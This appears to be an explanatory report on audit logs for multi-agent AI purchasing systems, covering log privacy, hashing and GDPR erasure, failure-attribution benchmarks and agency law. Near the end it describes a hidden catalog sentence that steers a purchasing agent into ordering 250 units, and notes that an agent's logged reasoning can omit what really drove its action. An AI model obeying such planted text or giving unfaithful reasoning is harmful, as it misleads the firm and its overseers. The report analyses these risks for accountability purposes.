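A log detailed enough to settle the dispute over the 500 units also contains a lot of information the companies would rather keep private, and some about people who had nothing to do with the purchase. Some of this appears only in the messages themselves, but an outsider could infer much of the rest from metadata, such as which tool the agent used, when, and with whom.

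| Whose information | In the content | In the metadata alone |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | Instructions in their own words, approvals | Working hours, and how long they took to approve an order |
| The firm | Parts, quantities, prices, spending limits | Which suppliers it uses and how often it buys |
| The supplier | Quotes and discounts | When a regular customer starts asking competitors for prices |
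| Other people | Names, addresses and messages in documents the agent read | That the agent opened someone's customer file just before contacting a debt collector |

The Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues can encrypt the details of each action, but its short records leave the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity readable. Public anchoring reveals a little more. If the recorder anchors a batch after every 100 records, anyone can see from the blockchain how busy the agent is, and a competitor might notice that the agent's activity has doubled since last month. Anchoring at fixed times would hide this.

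### What certificate logs gave away

Certificate Transparency shows that a public log can reveal a lot, even when it records certificates that websites already show to every visitor. The logs gave outsiders an easy way to list the host names in those certificates, such as "staging.example.com". According to the 2023 survey *SoK*, attackers can now watch the logs for new services instead of scanning the internet for them.

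*The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of whether anyone monitors certificate logs for new host names. The researchers created 11 host names with random 12-character labels and revealed them only by obtaining certificates. Strangers' computers began looking up the names between 73 seconds and just over three minutes after the certificates entered the logs. One machine, probably run by someone with malicious intent, then probed 30 ports (possible entry points) on the researchers' servers.

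The logs also helped reveal host names that weren't in them. Scheitle and colleagues took common labels from the logs, such as "mail" and "api", combined them with known domains, and tested 210.7 million combinations. They found 18.8 million more existing host names, only 1.1 million of which were in a large database of known names.

Roberts and Levin (2019), in *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, searched domain names in Certificate Transparency logs for private information. They found more than 130,000 usernames from seven websites, 5,861 email addresses of people using an IBM database service, and over 4,000 customers of a Microsoft security service. A television company's certificates revealed that it was developing an app for Samsung TVs eight months before the release. Roberts and Levin could also chart a website's growth by noting when each username first appeared.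 If a public log had an entry for each of a supplier's customers, competitors could identify those customers and track the supplier's growth.

Websites can hide some names with a wildcard certificate, which covers every name at one level, such as "*.example.com". *Structure and Origin of CT Based Domain Lists* (Lehle, Sattler and Zirngibl, 2023) found that wildcards made up 18 percent of a list of domains taken from the logs. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to log certificates without revealing subdomains. Roberts and Levin note that the timing of entries could still show how a website was growing. Neither remedy removes names already in the logs, where they remain even after a website shuts down.

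The same openness helps defenders. Scheitle and colleagues used the logs to find more than 126,000 domains that appeared to imitate five well-known companies, probably to steal passwords. An agent log that only the parties could read would expose much less information, but no outsider could search it for fraud.

### Guessing what a hash hides

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail stores hashes in place of inputs and tool parameters. It also has an optional "content fingerprint", a SHA-256 hash of the full content of an action. An attacker who can guess the content can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the fingerprint, even though the fingerprint, according to the draft, "cannot be reversed to recover the original data".

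Suppose a competitor obtains the hash of `{"price":40,"quantity":500}`. It can hash every combination of a whole-euro price up to 1,000 and a quantity up to 10,000, and look for a match. A computer that calculates a million hashes a second could try all ten million combinations in ten seconds. A canonical form makes the search easier, because the competitor doesn't have to guess the field order or the spacing. A ten-digit phone number has at most ten billion possible values, which the same computer could try in under three hours. Long documents are harder to guess, but anyone who has a copy of one can hash it to check whether the agent read it.

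The recorder can prevent this by hashing a secret random value r, often called a salt, together with the content X:

H(r || X)

If r is 32 bytes long, nobody can try all its possible values. The purchasing service gives the firm both X and r so that the firm can check an entry. Each entry needs its own random value. If entries shared one, identical orders would have the same hash, and anyone who learned the value could start guessing the contents of every entry.

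The Flight Recorder seems to have the same weakness as Sharif's format. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that checking a short record "reveals nothing about the event's content", but the record contains a hash of the unencrypted content, and their description doesn't mention adding a random value. Anyone with the record could therefore test guesses against the hash, even though the content is encrypted. Some of the content, such as the exact time of an approval, may be hard to guess, but it would be safer not to rely on that.

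### Erasure and append-only records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organizations process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and keep it only as long as they need it. People can also ask an organization to correct or erase their data. An append-only log, by contrast, keeps every entry unchanged.

The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for data needed to bring or defend against a legal claim. The purchasing service could therefore refuse to erase the employee's instruction while the companies argue over the 500 units. The exception probably wouldn't let the service keep every conversation forever in case somebody sues.

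In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published draft guidelines applying these rules to blockchains. It adopted the final version on July 7, 2026, with very few changes, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*. The final text, EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), partly excludes ledgers that a single organization runs for itself, but says its protective measures could be useful for any blockchain. Much of the reasoning also applies to other append-only logs.

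According to the guidelines, an organization can't excuse a breach of the GDPR by saying that deletion is technically impossible, or assume that it may keep data for as long as the blockchain exists. If nobody planned for deletion, complying may mean deleting the whole blockchain. Corrections are easier, because adding a later entry that cancels the earlier one is sometimes enough.

The EDPB prefers blockchains that only approved participants can use, because they make it clearer who is responsible for the data. It accepts public blockchains only where public access is necessary for the purpose. In its consultation report, the EDPB (2026) dismissed complaints that its guidelines "ban public blockchains" as general opinions unrelated to the guidelines' substance.

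The advice on hashes is harder to follow. The EDPB says a hash without a salt or key generally doesn't protect personal data well enough on a public blockchain. A salted hash still counts as personal data, but should no longer be linkable to a person once the operator deletes the salt. In one passage, the EDPB recommends recording only a proof that the data exists, such as a keyed hash, but in another it advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain because erasure is difficult.

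The guidelines also suggest a "perfectly hiding" commitment, which fixes a single piece of data instead of a whole log. Any possible order could have produced the same commitment with some random value, so once the operator deletes the order and its random value, no amount of computing power can recover them from the commitment. But the same property weakens the evidence if somebody breaks the underlying scheme, because the purchasing service could then find a random value that makes its old commitment to 500 units match an order for 50. A salted hash seems a better choice for an order that may end up in court.

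Signing keys may be personal data too, if they identify someone. The EDPB applies retention limits both to such keys and to the blockchain transactions signed with them. If the employee signed every mandate with one personal key, anyone who knew whose key it was could link all the employee's purchases. Using a new key for each mandate would avoid this, as long as the firm kept the list of key owners separately and eventually deleted it.

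A hash may be personal data for one holder but not for another. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people it relates to. An independent log operator that received only salted hashes might therefore have few duties under the GDPR, while the purchasing service, which held the salts and the orders, would have to comply in full.

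### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A court can make a company keep data it had promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused their request that OpenAI preserve all of ChatGPT's output logs. She asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize the chats users wanted deleted, but OpenAI didn't say it would do so without an order.

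On May 13, 2025, the court in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court refused a few days later to reconsider or narrow the order.

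OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out which services were affected:

| Affected | Not affected |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| The API, which other companies' software uses | API customers with a zero-retention agreement |

OpenAI normally removes deleted chats and API content within 30 days. If the purchasing service had run its agent on an ordinary API account that summer, OpenAI might have had to keep details of the firm's orders for longer, even though the firm had no dealings with OpenAI or the newspapers. Customers with zero-retention agreements were not affected because OpenAI had never stored their data.

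The duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement filed in October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI must also keep preserving logs from accounts associated with a list of website domains, wherever the requests come from. OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can see the stored data.

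Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. In July, the publishers asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. An operator that deletes its agents' logs on a schedule could face the same accusation if it keeps deleting them once a lawsuit looks likely.

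### Deleting the content and keeping the proof

The simplest way to reconcile erasure with an append-only log is to log only salted hashes and keep the content in ordinary storage. The operator can then delete the content and its salt without changing the log, so the hash chain still verifies. But copies of the content may survive in backups or at other companies.

If the operator encrypts each entry with a separate key before storing it, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy of the entry unreadable. This fails if somebody has copied the key or saved the decrypted text. The European Data Protection Board warns that encrypted personal data is still personal data, and that somebody may eventually break the encryption.

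The Flight Recorder derives its encryption keys with HKDF, a function that turns a secret and a label into a new key and can't be run backward:

K_t = HKDF(master, epoch_id_t)

k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, event_id_i)

The operator keeps the master secret, K_t is the key for epoch t (a batch of records), and k_{t,i} encrypts the content of event i in that epoch. If an arbitrator needs to read the order and two other events out of a thousand, the purchasing service hands over three keys, and the arbitrator can't use them to work out any of the others.

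An arbitrator or auditor who gets K_t, however, can compute the key to every event in the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the scheme allows selective disclosure only when the operator cooperates, not when a court forces it to hand over K_t. The batch might include other customers' orders, which the firm's lawsuit could then expose. Using a separate master secret for each customer would limit this exposure.

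These linked keys also make erasure difficult. Destroying k_{t,i} does not erase the event while the service still has K_t or the master secret, because the service can recompute the key. To erase one event by destroying keys, the service would have to save all the other keys individually and then destroy both K_t and the master secret. Independent random keys avoid this problem and take up only about 3.2 MB for 100,000 events.

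Sharif's format replaces an erased record with a "tombstone" that keeps the record's identifier, timestamp, hash and link to the previous record, so that a verifier can still match the next record's link. The draft recommends keeping the content fingerprint as well. Since the fingerprint has no salt, anyone could use it to test guesses about the record's content, which undermines the draft's claim that tombstones remove all personal data.

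The tombstone also weakens the protection of older entries. Without the original record, a verifier can't recompute its hash to confirm which earlier record it linked to. The purchasing service could rewrite everything before the tombstone, change the tombstone's link to match, and leave the later records alone. The draft recommends but doesn't require a closing record with a hash of every link in the session, which would expose the change if an outsider held a copy. Logging short records without personal data is safer because the operator never has to remove a link. Safe deletion in a history tree is another way to keep the remaining entries verifiable.

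A redactable signature lets a party show an outsider part of a signed record and hide the rest, without erasing anything from the original. In a simple version, the purchasing service hashes each field of the order with a separate random value, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes and signs the root. The supplier can later show a court the quantity and price but only the hash of the employee's name. The court recomputes the root and checks the signature. The supplier could also hide a cancellation clause that hurts its case, so the signed data should state which fields must stay visible.

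All of these methods let whoever holds the content, key or salt destroy evidence. If only the purchasing service can decrypt the planning agent's correction, it could delete the key and claim that data-protection law required it. If the firm has a copy of the key, the evidence is safer, but both companies must delete their copies to fulfill an erasure request. A reasonable compromise would be for an independent custodian to hold the keys and delete them on an agreed date unless one of the parties reports a dispute. A court could still order the custodian to keep them.

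### Redress, surveillance and theft

The strongest reason to keep full logs is that people may need them to challenge what an agent did. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that a person who delegates a task to an agent should be able to see how it used its authority and contest the result. If the firm blamed the employee for the 500 units, the employee would need the original instruction to show that they had asked for 50. A hash of the instruction would help only if somebody still had the text. If an agent refused someone a loan, that person would need to see what it had read about them.

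The same log would let a manager see everything the employee had asked the agent, including questions about illness or another job. Thieves would also want it. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Tamper-evident logging would have prevented neither incident, since reading or copying a log doesn't change it. A leaked agent log can do more harm than a leaked chat history, because the agent's tool calls may contain passwords.

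AI companies disagree about how much customer data to keep. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic expected this to be unpopular, but called it essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests. OpenAI agreed that it needed to look across requests, but said it could do so without keeping readable data. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing a system that sends the company only a narrow safety signal. The customer keeps the data on its own computers, or OpenAI stores it encrypted under keys that the customer controls.

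Both companies designed these policies to catch misuse, so they would do little for the firm. If the purchasing service used an Anthropic model, Anthropic might delete its copy of the reply proposing 500 units before the invoice was overdue. With OpenAI's system, the purchasing service, which has an interest in the outcome, would control access to the reply. The firm could require the service to keep the full content of every order until the deadline for a claim had passed, and to delete price requests and other routine messages after a month. That would protect privacy better than keeping everything, but a deleted message might have explained where the extra zero came from.

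## Working out causes from a record

Suppose the three companies' logs are complete and every signature is valid. The logs show what each agent did and in what order, but someone still has to work out which actions caused the overspending. The last entry is an invoice, which only reflects an earlier mistake. The oddest entry might be the ordering agent's fourth request for the same quote, which had no effect on the quantity.

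*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to count the films common to two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the right data. At step 16, another agent overlooked a film in the table, which caused the system to answer five instead of six at step 19.

Looking for odd entries works better on artificial errors than on real ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested a simple classifier that reads each step without the rest of the run. It located 65.7 percent of the errors that researchers had planted, while GPT-4.1, which could read everything up to that point, located 48.1 percent. On mistakes that agents made on their own, the classifier located 20.0 percent and GPT-4.1 located 54.5 percent. The planted and natural errors came from different mixes of tasks, which may explain some of this difference.

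### Counterfactual dependence

A better test is whether the outcome would have been different if the action had been different. If the ordering agent had ordered 50 units instead of 500, the firm would have owed 2,000 euros and stayed within its limit, so the overspending depended on the order.

This test fails when something else would have produced the same result. Suppose a backup agent was ready to order 500 units if the first agent's order failed. Without the first order, the backup agent would have overspent instead, so under this test the first agent's order wrongly doesn't count as a cause of the overspending.

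The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that handles such cases, which Halpern simplified in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Under the modified definition, a set of events X is a cause of an outcome Y if it meets three conditions:

1. X and Y both happened.
2. There is a set W of other facts, possibly empty, such that Y would not have happened if X had been different and everything in W had stayed as it actually was.
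3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

In the backup case, W contains the fact that the backup agent sent no order. With that fact held fixed, changing the first order prevents the overspending, so the first order is a cause.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility. It is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this one event. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote was decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1. In an election won 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. With the modified definition, the formula becomes

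ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where the bars mean the number of items in each set. An agent that took part in several causes gets the highest of its values.

The purchase can go wrong in several ways, where "changing" an order means reducing it to 50 units:

| What happened | What would have kept spending within 10,000 euros | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| One agent ordered 500 units | Changing the order | 1 |
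| Two agents each ordered 500 units | Changing both orders | 1/2 each |
| Two agents each ordered 150 units | Changing either order | 1 each |
| One agent ordered 500 units, and the planning agent skipped a check that would have stopped it | Changing the order or doing the check | 1 each |

When two agents each order 500 units, removing one order still leaves the firm 10,000 euros over its limit. The cause is therefore the pair of orders, and each order is only part of it. When they each order 150 units, the total is 12,000 euros, and removing either order would keep the firm within its limit. The agents that ordered more have a lower degree of responsibility, so the degree doesn't measure how badly an agent behaved. The degrees also don't have to add up to 1, so an arbitrator can't use them directly to divide the 20,000 euros.

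Even when only one order is wrong, the planning agent and the supplier share the ordering agent's degree of 1, because the purchase also depended on the planning agent's correct instruction and the supplier's acceptance. Distinguishing the agent that made the mistake from those that did their jobs therefore requires a criterion besides causation.

Omissions make this problem worse. The planning agent could have stopped the order, but so could the firm's chief executive, who had never heard of it. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that a theory of causes must also take account of what normally happens. The planning agent's failure to check counts as a cause because a rule required the check, while nobody expected the chief executive to check orders for parts.

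Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what an agent knew. Suppose one of two ordering agents had information implying a 20 percent chance that the other would also order 500 units. The first agent's degree of blame is the average of its possible degrees of responsibility, weighted by their probabilities: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9. To estimate such probabilities, an auditor would need a record of what the agent had read.

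Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of cause is right, and that the best he can do is show that a definition is useful. If the companies want an auditor to use this definition, they should agree on it before a dispute.

### Asking a language model to find the error

Most research on failures in groups of agents has the simpler aim of naming one agent and one step as the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for this task, with 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems of agents. Three experts labeled each log with the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They spent about 84 hours on this and were initially unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

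Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge the logs. It was best at finding the agent when it read the whole log at once, and was right in 53.5 percent of cases. It was best at finding the step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but was right in only 14.2 percent of cases. When it read the whole log, it found the right step in about 9 percent of cases, slightly worse than guessing. On the longest logs, every method's accuracy on steps fell almost to zero.

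Results improved considerably in 2026. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also used GPT-4o but had it trace how errors spread from step to step. On logs from a hand-built system, their method found the right agent in 74.1 percent of cases and the right step in 32.8 percent. On logs from automatically generated systems, the figures were 66.7 and 50.0 percent.

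Deng and colleagues appear to have published the highest scores as of October 2026. Their method maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then follows each suspicious step forward to see whether a later one corrected it. With the open model GLM-5.2, it found the right agent in 72.3 percent of the Who&When logs and the right step in 52.7 percent. When the same model read the whole log without the method, it scored 62.5 and 17.9 percent, so the method accounts for much of the gain.

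They scored higher on part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 85.4 percent for agents and 80.3 percent for steps. According to *ReCast* (2026), this benchmark has 12,326 failed runs. Its makers planted errors in successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This makes the labels more reliable, but planted errors can be too easy to spot. In two of the benchmark's systems, Xu and Gao's classifier found 95 to 100 percent of the errors by reading each step's reasoning in isolation.

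In one of these systems, planting the error also removed the agent's reasoning from all later steps, so picking the last step with any reasoning identified the error 99.7 percent of the time. Judges trained on this system's labels scored nearly 100 percent, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Untrained judges lost at most nine points. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a judge could find the cause of a real purchasing mistake.

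Naming only one step is also inadequate for some failures. If the ordering agent announced a plan to buy 500 units and the planning agent then skipped its check, only the ordering agent is at fault under the Who&When rule, because its mistake came first. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes such rigid labels and describes a benchmark that records several experts' views of each failure. *RecordRoute* (2026) also allows more than one acceptable answer.

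Hindsight can also bias a judge that already knows the outcome. *CoLFA* (2026) therefore instructs the model to assess each action by the information available at that step. If the supplier's catalogue wrongly listed the parts in packs of ten, an agent that trusted it and ordered too many acted reasonably.

These judges mostly estimate what would have happened if a step had been different. Running the agents again gives better evidence. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents. The system changes the model, the instructions and the tools separately and reruns the failure where possible. If this doesn't isolate a cause, the system labels the failure "multi-cause or unknown".

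### How Audita works

Du and Chen's Audita combines reruns with signed records and degrees of responsibility. Every message between agents contains its author, its content, the effect it should have and the hashes of the earlier messages it acts on, all signed by the author. By citing a message, the author admits to acting because of it, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the connection. A recorder stores the messages, with delivery receipts, in a Merkle tree whose root goes to the other parties.

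For the disputed purchase, the audit would go like this:

1. The parties state the outcome to explain, such as "orders exceeded 10,000 euros". The software follows the citations back from the orders.
2. It checks whether each message's effect actually arrived. If a second agent also sent an order for 500 units but the supplier's system rejected it, that order gets a degree of zero.
3. It finds the smallest sets of remaining messages that meet the modified definition of cause, and calculates each agent's degree. A required check that nobody did counts as an event too.
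4. It reruns the agents with each proposed cause changed, and reports the cause only if this prevents the overspending or makes it sufficiently less likely.

The verdict covers four questions from negligence law: what duties each agent had, whether it breached them, whether it caused the outcome, and how much harm resulted. Audita calls an agent culpable only if it breached a duty and was a cause. The second agent in step 2 is therefore not culpable, because it breached its duty by ordering too much but caused no overspending. Neither is the planning agent, whose correct instruction was a cause but breached no duty. The verdict also labels any agent that merely passed on someone else's mistake.

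Du and Chen make three assumptions:

- Auditors can rerun the agents exactly. With models hosted by another company, they may have to settle for repeated runs and a statistical estimate.
- All influence between agents goes through the recorded channel.
- Nobody steals a signing key.

The disputed purchase would probably strain all three, because the purchasing service may use a closed model, its engineers can telephone the supplier, and its key sits on a server.

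### What Du and Chen prove

Du and Chen's first main theorem is that Audita never finds a rule-following agent culpable, even if other agents conspire against it. Each duty must be a rule that software can check using only the agent's own signed messages, the duties it left undone and the messages it received, so another agent's accusation can't create a breach. They acknowledge that this result follows from how they constructed the verdict. The theorem doesn't show that the rules are fair.

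The rules have to protect innocent agents because conspirators can make an innocent agent a genuine cause of a violation. Suppose somebody at the purchasing service programs the ordering agent to buy 500 units if the planning agent sends its usual delivery note, and 50 units otherwise. The planning agent sends the note, as it should. Without the note, the firm would have stayed within its limit, so the note caused the overspending. Every signature is valid, and a rerun confirms the result.

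Audita would give the planning agent a degree of 1 but find no breach. If the parties had registered how the ordering agent should normally behave, the auditor could also rerun the purchase with the ordering agent behaving that way. The note would then no longer lead to overspending, which shows that the planning agent became a cause because the ordering agent deviated from its normal behavior. Du and Chen prove that an auditor can always produce a certificate of this kind, which names the responsible deviations and lets others check them by replay.

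Another theorem shows that destroying evidence never leads to a clean acquittal, but only if a published root already covered the missing messages. When messages are missing, Audita calculates the degree of responsibility for every possibility that fits the surviving record and reports the range. Suppose two agents each ordered 500 units and someone deletes one order from the record. The agent whose order remains has a degree of 1/2 if the missing order took effect and 1 if it didn't, so Audita reports a range from 1/2 to 1. Deleting evidence against a guilty agent also makes the verdict uncertain, and the verdict names the author of each missing message.

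The last theorem sets a limit on any auditor who has only the record. No standard can both clear every agent that follows the rules and catch every harmful error, because an agent can follow every rule and still cause harm through an honest mistake. For example, the firm might tell the ordering agent to "buy enough parts for next month", and the agent might carefully calculate 500 from a reasonable but wrong forecast. To catch all such errors and condemn nobody else, the auditor would have to know the right quantity, which the record doesn't contain.

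### How well Audita performed

Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of agents solving school math problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers found answers, an aggregator combined them according to a fixed rule, and a verifier checked the result. The error is the total difference between the responsibility a method reported and the answer key, so lower is better:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
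| Language model that names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value, which averages an agent's effect over different combinations of agents | 0.223 |
| Audita, with the correct math answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct math answers | 0.159 |

Without information about each agent's duties, Audita did no better than changing one step at a time, so its advantage here came from that information. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and a current model might do better. When Du and Chen used a much smaller model throughout, Audita had an error of 0.111, compared with 0.041 for the Shapley value.

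They also built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated accidents in a facility with several robots. Audita made no errors on any of the benchmark's main types of accident. In 300 accidents that no agent had caused, Audita blamed nobody, while the language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". In another 74 accidents, a robot struck a worker because a supervisor hadn't sent a required stop command. Audita blamed only the supervisor. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67 to 100 percent of runs unless their list of suspects included the supervisor.

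Du and Chen calculated the correct answers from the same definitions of responsibility and duty that Audita uses, so these results are less independent than they look. They wrote separate software for the robot accidents, so the perfect scores are good evidence that Audita calculates these quantities correctly, but the scores don't show that an arbitrator would agree with the definitions. Also, a judge that can name only one culprit can't match an answer key that assigns two agents half the responsibility each.

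The same problem affects the finding that 138 of 145 failures on the math problems had joint causes. The aggregator had a duty to combine the solvers' answers correctly, and the answer key listed the aggregator as a cause whenever correct combining would have prevented the failure. Under different duties, fewer failures might have counted as joint.

Du and Chen based CulpaBench on 42 public reports of robot accidents, but none of the accidents had two causes that were each sufficient alone. They took that type of case from legal and philosophical writing. Such cases seem more likely in purchasing, where a duplicate order would be an example, than in factory accidents, but Du and Chen didn't test purchases.

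A reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8 percent of cases on Who&When, where nobody can rerun the agents. Three ways of prompting the same language model scored between 41 and 51 percent. Audita's advantage therefore depends on rerunning the agents.

When Du and Chen changed the duty standard but kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8 percent of cases. If the purchasing service's only duty was to follow the latest quantity it received, it would not be culpable for passing on a mistaken instruction for 500 units. It would be culpable if it also had to query any order over 10,000 euros. The companies therefore need to agree on these duties before a dispute begins, because otherwise each can choose the standard that favors it.

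Calculating the degrees also becomes slow, because the time roughly doubles with each additional possible cause, from 0.92 seconds for eight to 62 seconds for 14. At that rate, 20 possible causes would take more than an hour. That would be acceptable for a 20,000-euro dispute, but an auditor couldn't calculate exact degrees for a run with hundreds of suspicious steps.

Du and Chen also measured the effect of agents influencing one another outside the record. When they moved 31 percent of the coordination in their simulation to unrecorded channels, Audita missed 15.7 percent of the responsibility. It didn't assign too much responsibility to any agent in 1,200 simulated incidents. These figures apply only to the channels they chose to hide, and a single unrecorded message, such as an engineer's phone call, could matter more in a real dispute.

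## Responsibility along a chain of delegation

Suppose an audit finds that the ordering agent's message caused the overspending. The supplier's acceptance was also a cause, but nobody would hold the supplier responsible for that alone. A court or arbitrator will usually also ask whether a person or company had authority for the act, what they knew, what they could control and what duty they owed. Logs are better evidence on some of these questions than on others.

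Duties mostly come from contracts, company rules and the law. If the contract required the purchasing service to query any order over 10,000 euros, the log can show that it failed to do so, but not whether it should have had that duty. Du and Chen offer Audita's verdict as an input to human and legal judgment, not a substitute for it.

A log may not show what people at the firm knew. Suppose the ordering agent announced at 10:03 that it planned to buy 500 units, then sent the order at 10:06. The firm's log can prove that its software received the announcement three minutes before the order, but perhaps no employee saw it. If a manager approved the plan after two seconds, they probably didn't read it, and even a delay of forty seconds wouldn't prove that they understood it.

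The same three minutes matter for control. Permission settings show who could have canceled the order, and the timestamps show how long they had. An employee who was in a meeting during those minutes had little real control. The service had more, because it had decided to let its agent buy without a limit on amounts. That decision won't appear in a log of the purchase, so an investigator would also need a record of changes to the system, like the one Ojewale and colleagues propose.

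### Authority in agency law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarizes the US rules on when one party's acts bind another. Courts often follow it, though it isn't binding. It describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so neither the planning agent nor the ordering agent is an agent in the legal sense. The purchasing service can be one, because it is a company. The supplier has three ways to argue that the service's order binds the firm.

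The service has actual authority to make a purchase if it reasonably believes, from what the firm has told it, that the firm wants the purchase. A signed mandate for 50 units is strong evidence that the service had no actual authority to buy 500. If the planning agent had mistakenly written 500, the service could argue that its belief was reasonable, unless it had also received the employee's mandate with the 10,000-euro limit.

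Apparent authority depends on what the supplier reasonably believed because of something the firm said or did. The service's own assurances don't count. If the firm had told the supplier to treat the service's orders as the firm's own, it might have to pay for all 500 units, even though it had never authorized them. A limit the supplier didn't know about wouldn't protect the firm, so keeping the budget secret helps it bargain but weakens its legal position. If the order arrived with a mandate for 50 units attached, the supplier could hardly claim to have believed the service had authority to buy 500.

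The firm can ratify the order after it is placed. If it uses or resells the parts, it may be bound as if it had authorized the order from the start, but only if it knew the important facts. It must also accept the whole contract, so it can't ratify 50 units and reject the other 450. If the firm's warehouse software accepted the delivery automatically, the log would show the acceptance but not whether anyone at the firm knew about the order.

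If none of these arguments succeeds, the service may owe the supplier compensation for implying that it had authority. If apparent authority binds the firm, the firm can try to recover its loss from the service. The mandates therefore affect both who pays the supplier and who finally bears the loss.

Legal scholars disagree about how well these rules fit AI. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards of conduct and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) finds agency law useful for identifying the problems, but warns that monitoring and incentives may not work well on systems that act quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. An objective standard suits the disputed purchase because an arbitrator can ask whether a careful purchasing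 service would have let the order go out, without deciding what a program intended.

### When every signature is valid

An authentic record can lead investigators to the wrong party. Suppose a stranger has hidden a sentence in an online parts catalog instructing purchasing software to order 250 units. The planning agent reads it and signs a mandate for 250 units instead of 50. At 40 euros each, they cost 10,000 euros, so the order passes every check against the employee's limit. The signatures lead from the employee through both agents to the supplier, but the stranger doesn't appear in the record because they signed nothing.

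Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when a user gets it to use its own permissions for something the user isn't allowed to do. The term comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy, which described a compiler, a program that translates source code, that had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no permission to overwrite that file told the compiler to save some output under the file's name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

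Hardy's remedy was for each request to carry the requester's own permission. This works if the program can identify the requester. But a language model receives the employee's instruction and the catalog as a single stream of text, and it can't reliably separate instructions from information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes defenses against hidden instructions among its priorities.

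An investigator can find the planted sentence only if the log kept the exact text that reached the model, including any words a human reader wouldn't see. The catalog's web address isn't enough, because the page may have changed since, or may show software different text than it shows people. With the exact text, the investigator can run the agent repeatedly with and without the sentence. If the agent asks for 50 units whenever the sentence is missing and 250 when it is present, the sentence very probably caused the change.

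Even a full list of sources may not show where the instruction came from, because the agent may have read hundreds of pages or stored the instruction in its memory during an earlier task that the investigator isn't examining. The saved text also seldom shows who planted it. Even if the investigator identifies that person, the companies may still argue about whether the firm should have let an agent with a budget act on unvetted websites.

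### Whether logged reasoning shows a motive

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but the text may leave out what influenced the action, and training can make such omissions more common. If the ordering agent had written "500 units will get a better price", an arbitrator might take that as the reason for the order even if something else had influenced it.

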